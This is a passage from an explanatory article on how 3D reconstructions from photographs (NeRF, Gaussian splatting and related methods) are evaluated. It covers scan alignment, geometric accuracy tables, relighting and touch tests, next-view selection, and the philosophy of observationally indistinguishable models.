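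Systems that start from one photograph need some alignment, because the photograph doesn't determine the scale of the scene. *Aligning Misaligned Benchmarks for Single-View Novel View Synthesis* (2026) first aligns the reconstruction by matching points between pictures, then scores only the regions that both views show. It found that adjusting the camera during the test could give largely misleading results when used alone, because it can't correct some misalignments.

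### Comparing a model with a laser scan

A reconstruction has its own origin, axes and unit of length, so it has to be aligned with the scan before anyone can measure errors. The alignment moves each point **p** to

s R**p** + **t**

where s is a change of scale, R a rotation and **t** a shift. These are the seven numbers that a faithful model may choose by convention. Any more freedom would hide real errors. For example, a separate scale for depth would turn a flattened relief back into a round head.

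Zieliński, Vykysalý and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Geometric Accuracy in NeRF and Gaussian Splatting*, determined the seven numbers without using the reconstructed surfaces. They put four printed markers of known size on a table, which fixed the axes and the scale in metres. A robot arm then moved a camera along the same path around 19 arrangements of everyday objects, taking 274 pictures of each arrangement. The objects came from a collection with laser scans. Before scoring, the researchers cropped each model to the object and removed all points below the table top.

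They measured the average distance from each model point to the scan, and from each scan point to the model. *Precision* is the share of model points within a chosen distance of the scan, here 2 mm. *Recall* is the share of scan points within that distance of the model. Each is easy to maximise alone. A model with a single correct point has perfect precision, and one that fills the room with points has perfect recall. The F1 score is high only if both are high.

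| Method | Model to scan (mm) | Scan to model (mm) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle splatting | 28.05 | 2.74 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Gaussian splatting | 5.24 | 4.05 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 2DGS (flat discs) | 3.15 | 4.92 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Nerfacto | 3.78 | 3.91 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| SVRaster (small cubes) | 3.18 | 4.32 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The best method depends on the measure. 2DGS has the smallest average distance to the scan, triangle splatting has the highest recall, and SVRaster has the highest F1 score.

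These scores also depend on the surface extraction method and the distance limit. Zieliński and colleagues extracted points in two ways from a method called radiance meshes, and got F1 scores of 0.14 and 0.41. *2D GauSS-MI* (2026) builds a mesh from rendered depth maps and accepts errors of up to 5 cm, 25 times the limit of 2 mm, so its F-scores can't be compared with those in the table.

### When the best pictures come from the worse shape

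Plain NeRF had the best image score and the worst shape on the truck that Orsingher and colleagues tested in 2022, and more recent work has found similar reversals. *PLS-GS* (Harikumar, Fontan and colleagues, 2026) attaches blobs to surfaces measured by lidar, a laser scanner, and penalises blobs that drift away. Scaffold-GS also attaches blobs to fixed points but doesn't hold them to a surface. Across five large outdoor scenes, PLS-GS had 1.47 times the precision of Scaffold-GS but a slightly lower image score. Starting Scaffold-GS from the lidar points hardly improved its precision, so the measured points alone did not keep the blobs in place. However, PLS-GS received the same lidar data that later served as the reference, so its advantage in geometry is partly built in.

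*When Digital Twins Meet Large Language Models* (2025), on simulation for self-driving cars, also found that Gaussian splatting had the best image scores, while a method that builds a continuous surface was closer to the reference scan. The paper proposes using Gaussian splatting for appearance and the surface method for shape.

Different training targets can produce such reversals. *G²SR* (2026) fits its blobs to features detected in the photographs instead of to the pixels, and discards blobs that are inconsistent between views. Its image scores are 4 to 6 dB below those of the leading method. The paper attributes this to the training target and argues that discarding blobs protects the geometry. Wang and Miller loosened the limits on colour and found that these limits also matter.

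The two kinds of score don't always test prediction equally. For DTU, *2DGS-R* (2025) follows an earlier practice of measuring image quality on the training photographs. The scan still provides new data for testing the shape, but the image score measures only how well the model fits those photographs.

### Relighting, moving and touching

The tests so far leave the scene alone. Changing it can separate models that no photograph of the unchanged scene could distinguish.

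Relighting works best as a test when the lamp's position is known. With the lamp at 45° to a wall, a nose that sticks out 2 cm from the wall casts a 2 cm shadow, while a model that flattens the nose to 1 cm gives a 1 cm shadow. If the lamp's position is unknown, the bas-relief ambiguity remains, because a lamp at a shallower angle to the wall would give the flattened nose the same 2 cm shadow.

Moving an object shows which parts of a model are linked. In the room with the mirror, sliding the bookcase 50 cm to the left also moves its reflection. If the model contains a second room behind the glass, the two bookcases are separate objects, and moving the first does not move the second.

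Moving an object a known distance also shows how far away it is. The car in the street could be 4 m long and 10 m away, or 8 m long and 20 m away. If someone rolls it 1 m further from the camera, its image shrinks to 91% (10/11) of its original size if the car started 10 m away, and to 95% (20/21) if it started 20 m away. Adding an object can also distinguish a faithful model from a rival. A broomstick held 3.5 m from the cameras would be visible in front of the true wall, but the sheet in the rival model would hide it.

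Touch can correct even a laser scan. A scanner measures how long light takes to return, and the distance calculation assumes that the light went straight out and back. If a beam hits a mirror facing a bookcase 2 m away, it bounces to the bookcase and returns the same way, so the scanner reports a surface 2 m behind the glass. The photographs and the scan are then both consistent with a room behind the mirror that doesn't exist. A robot that reaches for a book in that room will hit the mirror, which reveals the error.

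Touching an object also requires a more accurate model than rendering a picture of it. Zieliński and colleagues chose distance limits of 2 and 5 mm because robots need that precision to handle objects. With ordinary Gaussian splatting, a quarter of the points were more than 5 mm from the real surface. A robot using those points could close its gripper too early or push the object over.

Pushing or lifting an object tests properties that don't affect light, such as whether a sealed steel box is full. This only works for objects within reach, and it doesn't reveal their colours.

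### Choosing the next photograph

If several models fit the existing photographs, the most useful new one is from the position where their predictions differ most. With K candidate models, a program can render a possible view from each of them and calculate how much the colours vary:

V = average over pixels of (1/K) Σₖ (Cₖ − C̄)²

Here Cₖ is the colour that model k predicts for a pixel, and C̄ is the average over the models. For the wall and the sheet, V is small halfway between two cameras and large at 1 m beyond the end of the row.

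Training several models takes a lot of compute, so some methods estimate the benefit of a new view from a single model. FisherRF, from 2024, uses *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly the predicted pixels respond to small changes in the model. It relies on the same kind of derivatives that Goli and colleagues used to find the loosely constrained parts of a trained NeRF. A new view is valuable if its pixels respond strongly to model changes that the existing photographs hardly constrain.

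When the camera moves sideways by a distance b, a point on the wall at depth Z shifts by fb/Z in the image, where f is the focal length. This shift changes with depth at a rate of fb/Z². For a 50 mm lens and a depth of 4 m, the rate is about 0.3 mm per metre of depth after a 10 cm step and 3.1 mm after a 1 m step. Fisher information grows with the square of this rate, so if both new photographs can be matched to the original equally precisely, the one taken after the 1 m step provides 100 times as much information about the depth. The advantage disappears if the camera moves so far that the same surface is no longer in view.

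An even simpler rule is to choose the position furthest from any existing camera. It needs only the camera poses, whereas FisherRF requires a trained model, as *Mind the Gap* notes. *Mind the Gap* tested the rule on photographs with a missing sector, adding one, three, five or eight pictures from that sector.

The rule beat random choice in 31 of 40 comparisons. With one added picture, it did better in nine of ten scenes, and its average advantage across all ten was 0.60 dB. With eight added pictures, it did better in six scenes, and the average advantage was 0.24 dB. For a tree stump, it did 2.1 dB worse than random choice with five added pictures. The experiment measured images rather than shapes, and each added picture also brought the training cameras closer to the remaining test views.

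A rule that chooses new camera views by where the candidate models disagree cannot find an error that they all share. If every model puts a false room behind a mirror, their predictions agree there, and the rule will send the camera elsewhere.

### If two models agree on every possible observation

Philosophers disagree about what to say when no observation of any kind could separate two models. Leibniz argued that shifting the whole universe sideways would change nothing, since nobody could detect the shift. Samuel Clarke, who defended Newton's view of space, replied that everything would be in a different place whether or not anyone could tell. Henri Poincaré later imagined that everything, including rulers and human bodies, grew a thousand times larger overnight. He concluded that it would be better to say that nothing had changed.

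In Leibniz and Poincaré's view, two such models are the same model written in different notations. This view explains why nobody argues about whether the true origin of a room is in the corner or at the first camera. If a supposed difference could never affect anything, it is hard to say what it would mean for one model to be right about it.

Those who side with Clarke object that this confuses what exists with what people can find out. They can also point out that claims that something is forever unobservable have a poor record. In 1835, Auguste Comte wrote that nobody could ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, and within about 25 years scientists were determining it from their light. Bas van Fraassen takes a third position, that we can accept a theory because it fits everything observable without believing its claims about the unobservable.

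Further evidence can resolve most ambiguities about photographed scenes. Measuring a room settles its size, and touching a suspected mirror shows whether it is one. Knowing the camera parameters rules out projective distortions. The sphere that reproduces every outside view fails to reproduce the views from inside it. The differences that remain are mostly harmless, such as the choice of axes or the order in which a network stores its internal numbers. Poincaré's case of everything growing overnight is a candidate for the dispute only because the rulers grow too, so measurement can't detect the change.

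A demolished house is a harder case. If the only surviving photographs show the front, a model with a flat back and one with a rear conservatory agree on every observation anyone can still make. But someone could have walked around the house while it stood, and the models predict different pictures for that walk. If observations that someone could have made also count, even a follower of Leibniz can say that one of the models is wrong. Counting only future observations would imply that there is no longer any fact about what the back looked like, which few people would accept.

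### What each test can and cannot rule out

| Test | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby held-out view | Colours that change wildly between training cameras | Wrong shapes whose colours blend well between cameras |
| Distant held-out view, scored only where training cameras saw the scene | Many floaters and false surfaces | Errors that don't show from that position, such as a false room seen in a mirror |
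| Tracked points in a moving scene | Good pictures produced with the wrong motion | Errors between the tracked points |
| Laser scan | Wrong visible surfaces, whatever their colours | False rooms behind mirrors, hidden interiors, wrong colours |
| New lamp in a known position | Shadows mistaken for paint, flattened reliefs | Errors that leave the light and shadows unchanged |
| Moving or adding an object | False reflections, wrong distances, false surfaces that would hide the object | Errors in parts of the scene that the change doesn't affect |
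| Touching or lifting | False surfaces within reach, a wrong weight | Wrong colours, anything out of reach |
| Photograph where candidate models disagree most | Candidates that predict the wrong picture | Errors shared by all the candidates |
| Repeated training | The claim that the photographs and the program's fixed priors determine the shape | Errors that every run repeats |
| Transferring camera codes to another scene | Codes that work only in their own video | Wrong shapes that still give the right camera path |
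| Probes combined with interventions | The claim that a network ignores the depth or pose it encodes | Errors in quantities that nobody probed |
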